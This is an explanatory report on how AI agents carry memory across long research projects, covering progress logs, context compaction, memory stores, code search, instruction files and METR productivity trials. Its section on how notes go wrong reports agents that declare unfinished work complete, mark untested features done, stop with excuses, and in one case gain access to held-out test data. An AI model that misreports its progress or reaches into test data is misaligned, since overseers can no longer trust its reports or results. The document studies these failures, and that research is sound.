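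| Test | Agent | Without reminders | With reminders | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 command-line tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 8.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 2.4 points |
| τ²-Bench (278 service tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% | 6.8 points |
| τ²-Bench | Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 2.5 points |

The second model, which wrote the reminders, was Opus 4.6 in every case. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary membership. The agent paid compensation on the customer's word when it had no reminders, whereas with reminders it received a note to rely on the records. In a programming task, the second model kept track of the agent's repeated failed attempts to edit a file and eventually pointed it to a workaround.

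The gains are fairly small in absolute terms. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 solved seven more tasks and Opus 4.6 solved two more, which could easily be chance. Sonnet's larger gains may come partly from advice from a stronger model, since Opus gained much less from reminders written by another copy of itself.

Wu and colleagues also tried simpler versions with Sonnet 4.5 on τ²-Bench. Showing the agent all the notes at every step raised its score from 55.0% to 58.6%. Mem0, an existing memory system that fetches stored notes by search, reached 60.8%. Requiring a reminder at every step gave 61.5%, slightly more than the full system's 61.2% in that comparison. With the three service areas weighted equally, the full system scored higher, 64.3% against 63.5%, but each task ran only once, so gaps this small mean little.

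In the most informative version, the second model had no notes and saw only the task and the recent messages, and Sonnet still reached 60.8%. Sonnet presumably had all of that text in its context, so the second model mostly made it use information it already had. Some of the gain may have come from Opus's better judgement about what to do next, which this experiment cannot separate from the effect of a reminder. But a larger window alone seems unlikely to have produced the same gain.

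Reminders require an extra call to a strong model at every step, and poor ones can make agents perform worse. Agents scored slightly lower when their reminders came from a 27-billion-weight model that had not been trained to write them. After that training, the same model helped a different agent solve 41.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 37.6%.

### Going wrong before the window is full

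In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to make a profit. Epoch reported in 2025 that models sometimes behaved erratically and lost large sums well before their context windows were full.

Those were 2025 models, and newer ones still have related problems. Chen and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that frontier models on tasks lasting hours still lose track of earlier decisions, drift from their goals or declare half-finished work complete. OpenAI says its models before Astra sometimes treated a user's mid-task correction as a new goal and forgot the original request. It says Astra handles this much better, but gives no score. The improvement would matter more to a research project than Astra's 96.3% on the eight-reply test, because researchers often change direction without restating what they decided before.

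### What a research project needs most

Models recover stated facts most easily, and an ordinary text search can often find these too. Choosing the next experiment is harder because the model has to combine the results of many runs and exclude those from an old version of the data. The ATLAS scores suggest that the best models can do a good part of this in contexts of a few hundred thousand tokens, though real logs are messier than test questions.

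The example project is probably most at risk from decisions that nobody mentions again, such as the 0.9 cut-off. A useful test would put the reason for the cut-off in the first week's notes, give the model some other work on the filter two weeks later, and check whether it keeps the cut-off at 0.9. τ²-Bench tests something similar within a single customer conversation.

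## How do research logs and memos carry a project from one session to the next?

When the context window fills up or the job ends, the next session starts with only what earlier sessions left in files. Developers have settled on a fairly similar routine for long projects. The agent reads its standing instructions and the notes from earlier sessions, does a piece of work, tests it, writes down what happened and saves everything.

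### A cosmology program built over several days

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to write a Boltzmann solver, a program that calculates what the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, should look like for a given mix of ordinary matter, dark matter and other ingredients. Cosmologists already have two standard solvers, CLASS and CAMB, but the new one also had to be differentiable, meaning that it can calculate how its output changes with each input. This makes it much faster to find the input values that best fit telescope data. Specialist groups have built differentiable solvers with some of CLASS's features, typically over months or years. Mishra-Sharma, an Anthropic researcher who knew the subject only in outline, wanted to see whether an agent could go further with little steering.

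Anthropic had earlier spread the work on a C compiler over about 2,000 sessions, many of them in parallel. A Boltzmann solver is harder to divide because each stage feeds the next, and a small error in the physics of the early universe can affect every later stage. Mishra-Sharma thought a single agent working through the stages in order would suit it better, and such an agent needs to remember what it has already tried.

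Before the run, Mishra-Sharma and Claude worked out a plan and put it in an instruction file, CLAUDE.md, which Claude keeps in its context. The plan called for every feature of CLASS, full differentiability, and agreement with CLASS to within 0.1% on the main outputs, which is about how closely CLASS and CAMB typically agree. Claude could edit the file as it worked. An earlier version of Anthropic's post *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends that the file also cover what to do first in a new session, such as reading the current status and next steps before writing any code.

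The notes went into a progress file, CHANGELOG.md. According to Mishra-Sharma, a good one might hold the current status, completed tasks, failed approaches with the reasons they failed, accuracy figures at key points, and known limitations. The earlier version of the post calls the failed approaches the most important part, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. In its sample entry, the agent tried the numerical method Tsit5 on one set of equations, found the system "too stiff", and switched to Kvaerno5. In a stiff system, some quantities change far faster than others, which forces a general-purpose method like Tsit5 to take tiny steps. Code written after such a switch would contain only Kvaerno5, so a new session trying to speed up the program could easily try Tsit5 again if the notes didn't explain why it had failed.

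Claude could also check its progress without relying on its notes. It wrote tests that compared its results with those of CLASS and ran them continuously. Mishra-Sharma considers a check like this crucial for long autonomous work. It is just as important for the notes, since an accuracy figure in a progress file is only as reliable as the test that produced it.

The agent saved its work with Git, a version-control program that stores a snapshot of the project, called a commit, on request. The post suggests rules such as running the tests before every commit and never committing code that breaks a passing test. The snapshots let the agent go back if something went wrong, and Mishra-Sharma could follow its progress on a phone. He restarted the agent several times. To resume, someone only had to start a session and tell Claude to read the progress file and pick up the next task.

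After a few days the solver agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its outputs, short of the 0.1% target. Mishra-Sharma says the solver is not production-grade because it doesn't match CLASS closely enough in some regimes. For a while Claude tested the code at only one set of cosmological parameters, so errors elsewhere could go unnoticed. It also confused gauge conventions (different ways of writing the same equations) and spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. A progress file can stop an agent from repeating such a mistake, but it doesn't give a new session the expertise to spot different ones.

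This was a single project, reported by the company that makes the model, and nobody reran it without the progress file. The project shows that the routine can work, but not how much the notes contributed.

### A good entry and a poor one

In the example project on near-duplicate documents, doubling the batch size (the number of examples the model sees before each update) made training diverge. An agent in a hurry might write:

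> Day 4. Tried a bigger batch. Training blew up, so went back. Big batches don't work here.

A more useful entry for the same failure would be:

> Run 3 (day 4) used data set version 3, with the batch size raised from 256 to 512 and the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0006. The loss climbed from 2.9 to 11 between steps 3,100 and 3,400 and stayed there (logs/run3.txt, commit 7c1e). The learning rate is the likely cause, but I haven't tested that, so batch size 512 at 0.0003 hasn't been ruled out. I went back to 256 and 0.0003. From now on, I'll stop any run whose loss doubles within 500 steps.

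The first entry turns one bad run into a general rule, and a model reading it in the third week can't tell how much evidence there was for it. The second separates what happened from the guess about why, so a model in a later session can avoid the same failure and still try the larger batch at the old learning rate. The second entry is also only a little over 100 tokens long, while a full training log is 200,000.

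*Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets similar rules for the notes that one attempt leaves for the next. Each lesson must include the action or mistake, an exact fact that supports it, the correction, and a concrete check that would catch the problem if it came back. The writer must separate values it only tried from values that worked, and must not treat one failed attempt as proof that a task is impossible. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research in which agents were told to log completed work, decisions with their reasons, and the exact names of the files they had changed. An agent that followed this instruction would have recorded the reason for the 0.9 cut-off.

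More elaborate templates don't seem to help much. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) compared several note formats for an agent improving prompts for maths and question-answering tasks. A simple format (what worked, what did not, what to try next) did about as well as richer ones written for the task, and sometimes about 1% better. The richer instructions could lower scores by encouraging rigid or noisy summaries.

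### What compaction loses

A context window can also fill up mid-task, before the agent has written anything down. The harness then usually compacts the context. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. When token use crosses a threshold, Codex sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed request for a summary, and the session continues from the summary. Codex then warns the user that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

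Most coding sessions end before they need compaction. In *TraceLab* (2026), 9.7% of about 4,250 sessions were compacted at least once, and those averaged 3.7 compactions. The longest 1% or so had 33 or more. Compaction was much more common in Codex (18.4% of sessions) than in Claude (4.5%), which has a longer window. The example project would need about five compactions over its three weeks if its agent kept all 5.85 million tokens and compacted only when a million-token window was full.

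Compaction can't be safe in general. *KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument. Write C for the procedure that summarises a history. Because a summary is shorter than the history, two different histories can end up with the same one:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

If a later question has a different answer in H₁ than in H₂, the summary can't settle it. Suppose that in H₁ the pair rejected a cut-off of 0.8 because it removed worked sums, and in H₂ they rejected it because the filter ran too slowly. The summary of either history could be "cut-off set to 0.9". If someone later makes the filter faster and asks whether 0.8 is now acceptable, the answer is yes in H₂ and no in H₁. A longer summary lowers the risk but takes up more of the window, and nobody knows at the time of compaction which details will matter.

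The details that research depends on tend to be the first ones a summary drops. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries lose exact numbers, exceptions and edge cases before they lose general patterns. In its example, a summary includes the fact that the cancer drug erlotinib works against several related enzymes but leaves out the measurements of how strongly it acts on each one.

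*CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a further problem with mostly correct summaries. The model treats the summary as complete and stops going back to the documentation and the code, so small errors build up. Instead of summarizing, the paper's method keeps the user's instructions and the model's own messages word for word, drops the bulkiest parts of the conversation, and discards the kept text after two further compactions. The agent then has exact information about recent work but none about older work, so a separate log is essential.

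Among the coding agents whose source code *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined, only Google's Gemini CLI checked for lost information, by asking the model after each compaction whether anything critical was missing. There is also little evidence on how to compact well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found only one strong study, from 2025, which covered office, app and question-answering tasks but no coding. For now, the safest habit is probably to update the progress file often, so that the exact figures are on disk before a summary replaces them in the context.

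### One log or several stores

The simplest design is a single file that grows by one entry per experiment. It preserves the order of events, and anyone can read it. After a few hundred entries, reading it at the start of every session uses a lot of the context window and makes it easier for the model to overlook entries. One long-running study, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), had to add a periodic synthesis for this reason.

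*Camyla* (2026), a system that designs models to outline organs and tumours in medical images, has a built-in process for summarising its results. After each trial it keeps a short record of the change and its effect, and leaves the raw log out of later contexts. When all the trials of one proposal are finished, it condenses the records into a digest and merges that into a single global summary. The developers wanted to keep low-level errors, such as a typing mistake in the code, separate from conclusions like "this whole direction is a dead end". In one example, the overlap between the system's outlines and the correct ones rose from 0.71 to 0.82 over three cycles. The memory may have helped, but the system would probably have improved over three cycles without it.

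*Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives its agent one file for what happened, which it may only add to, and another for what it has learned, which it can correct. The instructions warn against putting the current position in the second file, since the position will be out of date by the time a later session reads it.

DiscoveryAgent, a research system from Stanford University, separates findings from code. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, reason that the agent directing the research needs to know what earlier work found, while the agent that writes programs needs to know what already exists in the code. The system works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis, and the directing agent starts every round with an empty conversation and a memory report. Three agents update that report between rounds:

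1. An integrator merges the new results into the old report and tries to keep every data point and technical detail.
2. An analyser marks passages that the system could shorten, rates the risk of losing detail in each, and lists what must survive.
3. A refiner makes only the low-risk cuts and checks that the listed details are still there.

Queen and colleagues split the job because a single agent that merges and shortens at once tends to drop details and overgeneralise. The programming agent has its own memory in two files, a short guide to the code that it reads at the start and a longer document that it searches when necessary. The system also saves its full state after every query and labels each Git commit with the round and query that produced it.

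*AUTOSCI* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides its memory by how long the information should last. A long-term store holds papers, concepts and methods for use in many projects, and a second store holds the project in progress. Every idea and experiment in the project store has a status. An idea moves from proposed to testing and ends as tested, validated or failed, and an experiment can end as completed or abandoned. The system also saves failed attempts in the long-term store so that later projects can find them. Before the system saves anything, a program checks its format and a separate reviewer agent checks its evidence, and they can block the entry. A maintenance routine later archives stale entries.

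These designs deal with real problems, but neither team measured whether its memory improved the research. In classifying variable stars, DiscoveryAgent reached 86.2% balanced accuracy, against 84.1% for an ordinary coding agent that someone kept prompting to continue. The two differ in many ways besides memory, and Queen and colleagues say that testing every part separately would have cost too much. AutoSci produced one paper in 27.3 hours and another in 22.6, and an automated reviewer rated them 6.3 and 5.8 out of 10.

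### Experiments that take the memory away

The clearest test comes from *LabBook* (2026). Its agent proposes a program, receives a score, and tries to improve on it in the next attempt. The agent keeps a short summary that it rewrites, and it can search a complete log of past programs and their scores. *LabBook* tests each of these parts by removing or replacing it over 30 attempts with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table gives the final scores on two of the nine tasks, where higher is better. One is the Heilbronn problem, a geometry puzzle about placing points so that no three form a very small triangle. The other is planning vehicle routes with pickup and delivery times.

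| What the agent has | Geometry puzzle | Vehicle routes |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and searchable log | 0.945 | 0.994 |
| Searchable log, no lasting summary | 0.887 | 0.909 |
| Summary and the best experiment so far, no search | 0.899 | 0.794 |
| Every past program and score in the context | 0.889 | 0.878 |
| Summary, no access to the log | about 0.633 | 0.667 |
| No memory | about 0.633 | 0.667 |

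Agents that had the summary but couldn't look up the original experiments did about as well as agents that started from scratch every time. Agents with only the log got most of the gain, and agents with both did best. Agents did worse with the full history in context than when they could search it. This fits the decline in accuracy on long inputs, and it suggests that a summary is most useful as a guide to the original record.

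These tasks give an exact score within moments of each attempt, unlike a three-week training experiment. The results also come from one model. Experiments of this kind can't remove every trace of earlier work either. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) tested a version without memory, in which the agent no longer saw the leaderboard, the knowledge file or recent activity but still edited the best code so far. That code contains much of what earlier sessions found out, but not the reasons.

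### How notes go wrong

A correct note helps only if the agent acts on it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes agents that tuned machine-learning models and carried a file of findings and prohibitions from job to job. The file ruled out training for 100 epochs (passes through the data), yet the agents tested that setting at least six more times over several runs. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system gave the agent the correct, latest value in 55 difficult test episodes, but the agent used it in only 30. Better retrieval barely changed this. Even agents with a clean, complete transcript ignored up to half of the facts in some tests. Wu and colleagues' well-timed reminders address the same weakness within a session.

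Entries can also go out of date. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two memory set-ups that returned the same top result for every query. When the results carried no dates, the model reading them scored 29.5 points higher with one set-up than with the other in one comparison, and 65.6 points higher in another. The difference must come from the rest of what the model received, where older versions of a fact can contradict the current one. Deleting the old versions solves this if the system can recognise that two notes concern the same fact, which current systems do poorly. But a research project shouldn't simply delete them, because an earlier version of a data set, for example, can explain why a later one was made. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that work over several sessions, describes memories labelled with their source, scope, confidence and staleness. These labels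 would let an agent keep an old entry without mistaking it for a current one.

Wrong notes seem to do more damage than irrelevant ones. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) added different kinds of bad entries to an agent's memory on four tasks, and misleading or conflicting entries lowered the agent's scores more than irrelevant ones did. The test was too small to show how large the difference is in general.

Agents can produce the misleading entries themselves. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memory of two personal-assistant agents after conversations in which one side proposed something and the user never agreed to it. Of the proposals the agents stored, they recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information. In the example project, "maybe try a cut-off of 0.85" on Thursday could become "the cut-off is 0.85" by Monday, and the model would have no reason to doubt it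 in the new session.

Mistakes in analysis can spread in the same way. In a genetics study, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as one family. This error undermined that round's conclusion and was found only in a later audit. An integrator that tries to keep every data point tends to preserve such errors along with the sound results.

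The detailed records make such errors easier to find. In a small preliminary study by Queen and colleagues, reviewers with an AI assistant that could search the full record found an average of 3.5 planted errors, compared with 0.25 for reviewers who had only the paper and the code. An audit found that an agent had gained access to test data during the protein study. The team identified the round where it happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and reran the later work. That would be the right response to the leaked test questions in the example project, but it is only possible if somebody has saved the earlier states.

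Notes can also make a project look finished when it isn't. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's engineering work from late 2025, says that later sessions saw the existing progress and wrongly declared the project complete. Agents also marked features as done without testing them from start to finish. Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session write a list of requirements, often more than 200, all marked as not yet passing, so that the next session could see what was missing as well as what existed. Mishra-Sharma describes a related problem, in which the agent stops partway with an excuse, such as that it is getting late. A simple loop can counter this by sending the agent back to work whenever it claims to be done, up to a set number of times. The loop works best with a measurable target, such as 0.1% agreement with CLASS, but many research questions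 have no such target.

### Training a model to write notes for its successor

Most of these systems rely on instructions to get a model to write good notes. Developers can also train the model to write them. The value of a note becomes clear only when a later session uses it, so the training can reward the model for how well that later session performs.

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, did this with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion weights. The model reads a long text in pieces. For each piece it can add, change or delete entries in a memory bank, and it then updates a short overall summary before its working context is cleared. It does not know what questions will come later. For each text, the researchers had the model do this 16 times, which produced 16 different memory banks. Fresh sessions then answered the same set of questions from each bank, with the option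 of searching the original text as well. Each note-taking session received this reward:

reward = 0.5 × (share of valid tool calls) + (average score of the later answers)

Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to repeat what it had done in sessions with above-average rewards. The question-answering sessions received their own rewards, so the model learned to write and read notes together. This training happens before deployment. The weights are then fixed again, and the model keeps its improved note-taking habits while the content of any particular project stays in the notes.

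The table shows average scores on 13 tests of recall and of learning from examples.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Note-taking and raw-text search, no reinforcement learning | 59.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, but no note-taking | 62.6 |
| Writing and answering trained separately | 64.7 |
| Full training, but no search of the original text | 57.7 |
| Full training | 75.9 |

Training added 16.2 points, and training the two skills together worked much better than training them one after the other. Without access to the original text, the trained system scored below the untrained one. As in LabBook, notes worked best alongside the full record.

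Zhang and colleagues also built a test that asks about a person's spending over up to 500 conversations. No single conversation contains the answer, so the model has to keep a running account. The model scored 30.5 untrained, 38.2 after general training, and 53.0 after training on this kind of task. Training did not make the model better or worse at adding numbers in isolation, so the gain came from better notes and better use of them. At 500 conversations the specially trained model scored 25.0, against 11.5 for the best competing method, but still got about three-quarters of the answers wrong.

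The model is small by current standards, and a larger one would probably do better. Applying the method to research is harder. A program can check a spending total immediately because it has an exact answer, but it may take weeks to learn whether a note about a failed training run was useful. The reward would also have to cover sessions on unrelated work, or the model might learn to apply every old lesson everywhere. It would need a penalty for length too, since otherwise the easiest way to avoid losing anything is to write everything down.

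## Can codebase search replace knowing the codebase?

Research notes contain only what somebody chose to write down, while a project's code has to specify every step the computer carries out. Patel has called the codebase a kind of external memory, and a model that can search it doesn't have to remember it between sessions.

Agents search because many codebases are too long to read in full. The example project's 20,000 lines are about 200,000 tokens, but SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has about 861,000 lines. At the same 10 tokens a line, that is 8.6 million tokens, far more than a million-token window holds. Training the model on the code would avoid the search, but the weights would be out of date after the next change.

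### Two ways to search code

With indexing, most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. A program splits every file into pieces, and a small model turns each piece into an embedding, as memory systems do with stored notes. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it too, and the index returns the pieces whose lists of numbers are most similar. A common measure is cosine similarity:

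similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

q is the list for the question and c is the list for a piece of code. q · c is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| and |c| are their lengths as vectors. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The agent can search several times and reword its question as it learns more. Assistants built into code editors, such as Cursor, generally work this way.

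In agentic search, the model lists the project's folders, opens files, follows references from one file to the next, and runs text-search commands such as grep, which prints every line containing a given string, all without an index. The terminal agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI search this way. Some of them hand the search to a second agent with its own context window, which sends back only a short result.

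Exact text search also has limits. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the definition of a function called getUser. Grep returns every line that mentions the name, including irrelevant ones. A language server, which analyses the code's structure, can return only the location of the definition.

### One question, two searches

Suppose the researcher asks, "Why does the evaluation script drop the last batch?" The example project's test set has 1,000 arithmetic questions, and the script processes them in batches of 64. Fifteen full batches cover 960 questions, and the last 40 never reach the model.

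An agent with an index can search for the question as the researcher phrased it, without knowing the name of the setting it needs to find. The top results might be the main loop of the evaluation script, a part of the training code that handles incomplete batches, and a function called make_loader that contains the setting drop_last=True. But the training code is a distraction, and if the indexing program split make_loader in two, the agent may receive the setting without the name of the function it belongs to. It then has to open the file to see which scripts are affected.

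An agent without an index might list the files and open the evaluation script, which calls make_loader but contains nothing about dropping data. A search for "make_loader" leads to the function's definition, where drop_last is true by default. The evaluation script never changes that default, so it skips the incomplete last batch. This takes only a few commands, and the match is exact. If the agent had searched for "batch" instead, it might have had to read hundreds of lines.

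Either agent can now explain that the script reuses a loader written for training, where skipping a few examples does little harm. But the researcher may have wanted to know whether somebody chose this behavior for evaluation on purpose. Perhaps a colleague kept the setting because a short final batch crashed the script on several chips, or perhaps nobody noticed it. The code is the same in both cases, so neither kind of search can show which is true unless a comment, commit message or note gives the reason. This matters because leaving out 40 questions can change the score by up to four points, twice the difference between runs that the researcher has learned to ignore.

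### Which kind of search works better?

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that used an index with one that could send a second agent to search the files. With each of four models, both agents answered the same 720 questions about 15 open-source Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority verdict of three software engineers on 84% of a sample of 800. The company Intellica Business Intelligence took part in the study, but the team built both agents with the open-source framework LangChain and was not testing a method of its own.

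| Model | Correct with index | Correct with delegated file search | Cost per correct answer, index | Cost per correct answer, delegated file search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | $0.21 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | $1.05 | $1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | $0.18 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | $0.01 | $0.29 |
| All four | 65.2% | 46.2% | $0.32 | $0.74 |

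Every model scored higher with the index, but Gemini 3 Flash accounts for much of the overall gap. The other three models scored about 9 points higher on average with the index. The gap was smaller on larger projects, but on SymPy, the largest, it was still 13.7 points on a 100-point grading scale.

The delegated searches failed most often at the hand-off between the two agents, in 414 of their 990 failures. In 91% of these cases the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer. Without the hand-off failures, the delegated design would have failed on about 20% of its runs, close to the index's 21.9%. Some of the runs with hand-off failures would probably have failed anyway, so the 20% estimate is probably too low. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that delegation can go badly wrong than that an index beats grep, because it didn't test a single agent using grep by itself.

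Two features of the test also favoured the index. First, the code never changed, whereas an agent on a research project edits its own code all day and needs an index that is updated to match. Updating an index costs little (embedding all 15 projects cost less than a dollar), but somebody has to build and monitor the process, and an outdated index can lead to errors that are hard to notice. Second, each question began in a fresh session. Delegated search keeps bulky output out of the main agent's context, which should matter more when one session covers many tasks, but Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues did not test such sessions.

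In other comparisons, the results depend on the model and the task. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) trained small models, including one with 1.7 billion weights, to find the files relevant to a request. Models that searched by meaning chose files more accurately than those that used grep, on both benchmarks and at every stage of training. They also learned to stop after a few searches, while the grep models kept needing more. This is probably because using grep requires guessing the names a project uses, which small models do badly.

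With a stronger agent, plain text search can do very well. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) tested LocAgent, which uses a graph of the code's structure, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from GitHub. LocAgent scored 59.5%, 23.7 points below an agent that started with grep. The grep agent sometimes stopped where the code called a function and never reached the function itself. The paper proposes keeping grep and adding short comments to the code that list which functions call which, so that a text search finds those connections too. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also cite the benchmark SWE-Explore, on which agents that explored the files were better than classical retrieval at finding the lines relevant to a change.

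### Do instruction files help?

The agent gets some knowledge of the codebase without searching for it. More than 60,000 open-source projects include an instruction file for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, like the one Mishra-Sharma used. The file typically describes the layout of the code, the commands for building and testing it, and the project's conventions.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these instruction files help. They ran Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and a 30-billion-weight Qwen model in Qwen Code. The agents attempted the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 recent, little-known Python projects, both without an instruction file and with a model-generated one. On the new tasks, they also tried the file written by the project's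 developers. A task counted as solved if the code passed its tests.

| Tasks | Instruction file | Change in success | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated by a model | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Little-known projects | Generated by a model | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Little-known projects | Written by developers | +2.4% | 0.21 | Up to +19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. None of these p-values is low enough to count as evidence of an effect, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

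The files are too short to explain the extra cost. Those written by developers averaged 641 words, or about 850 tokens. Agents with a file ran more tests, searched more and read more files. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 also used 22% more reasoning tokens with a generated file. The agents followed the files' instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. But descriptions of the project's layout did not help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps, presumably because they could already find those files by searching.

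*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness. Its experiment was smaller, covering three Python projects, and could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the instructions did reduce how often agents needlessly ran the full test suite.

These experiments measure only what the tests check. Suppose AGENTS.md explained that the 0.9 cut-off protects worked sums. An agent that read this might leave the cut-off alone, but a test of whether the filter runs would also pass at 0.8, so the score would not reflect the benefit. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to necessary instructions that the project's documentation does not already contain. The reason for the cut-off is a good example of what to include.

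### What the code leaves out

Code describes what a project does now and usually leaves out alternatives that somebody tried and rejected, such as the 0.8 cut-off. Git may have the earlier version if somebody committed it, but the commit message would also have to explain the change.

The code also doesn't show which results people distrust, so a search for "arithmetic accuracy" may return scores from the invalid second version of the data set alongside those from the fourth. A colleague's intentions can be just as hard to recover. A half-written function might be next week's work or an abandoned idea, so an agent could be wrong to complete it or to delete it.

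Queen and colleagues point out that a final report or notebook alone doesn't show which negative results changed a project's direction. They argue that researchers should treat the history of the work as a result in its own right and make it searchable.

Even a complete history would help only if the agent searched it at the right moment. An agent that wants to make the filter faster has no obvious reason to ask why the cut-off is 0.9. Agents have the same difficulty acting on an early instruction without a reminder, except that here the reason for the cut-off may never have entered the agent's context.

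Agents can also fail when they know exactly what to ask. In 54% of the index agent's failures in the test by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, the agent made an average of 12.6 tool calls without ever finding the right code. In 14.9% of its failures, it said that the code did not exist, a mistake that a person who knew the codebase would rarely make.

The 138 new tasks that Gloaguen and colleagues collected come fairly close to a test on unfamiliar code, because models are less likely to have seen such little-known projects in training. But all 12 projects had instruction files, so they had some documentation. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, and some were empty, so a model rewrote each one as a detailed task description, using the finished change as a guide. These descriptions gave the agents some details that a developer on the project could have filled in from memory.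 The researchers also removed the Git history, so the agents couldn't look for reasons in old commits.

### Developers who know their code

METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, ran an experiment with developers who had the knowledge of their codebases that agents lack. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who on average had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The tasks took about two hours on average.

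The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, for $150 an hour. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, strong models at the time, but could choose any tool or none. The study measured the change in working time as:

change = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), after adjusting for the difficulty that the developers had predicted. The unadjusted difference was 34%, partly because the AI group happened to have slightly harder tasks. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

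Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including that developers rely on undocumented knowledge of their code. One participant compared the AI to a new contributor, saying that it "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another knew from the data the code would handle that a line had to stay because of an unusual case of backwards compatibility, and found this very hard to convey to the model. Becker and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, supported only by what participants said.

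The evidence on familiarity is somewhat better. AI slowed developers more on tasks of a kind they knew well, and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. The other explanations for the slowdown were too much optimism about AI, the size and complexity of the projects, and unreliable AI output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code.

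Developers also learned things from the tools. One asked Cursor how the project tested outdated features and learned of a helper function they "didn't even know existed". Another, using Git hooks (programs that run automatically at points such as a commit) for the first time, thought AI had saved them three hours. Even a developer with years of experience knows only part of a million-line codebase, and search can fill in some of the rest.

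The trial used models from early 2025. METR's later data suggest that work is now faster with AI, though they don't rule out no change. METR (2026) reported on an experiment that began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new participants (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

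METR calls these results unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. A cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its new estimates of the speedup are probably too low.

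METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR sees reasons to doubt the size of that gain. Developers in the first trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

If the ten returning developers really did become faster, they did so on their own projects, where most of the unwritten knowledge presumably remained unwritten. That would suggest that better models can partly make up for not having that knowledge when an experienced person is there to correct them, but an agent working alone on a project for three weeks has no one to do that.

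### Which parts of project memory can search supply?

By searching the codebase, an agent can find most of the information in the files about the state of the work. At the start of every session, it can find the current settings, see which functions depend on them, and check which runs have produced results. It may also find details that the researcher has forgotten. But it can learn which results are invalid only from a written record.

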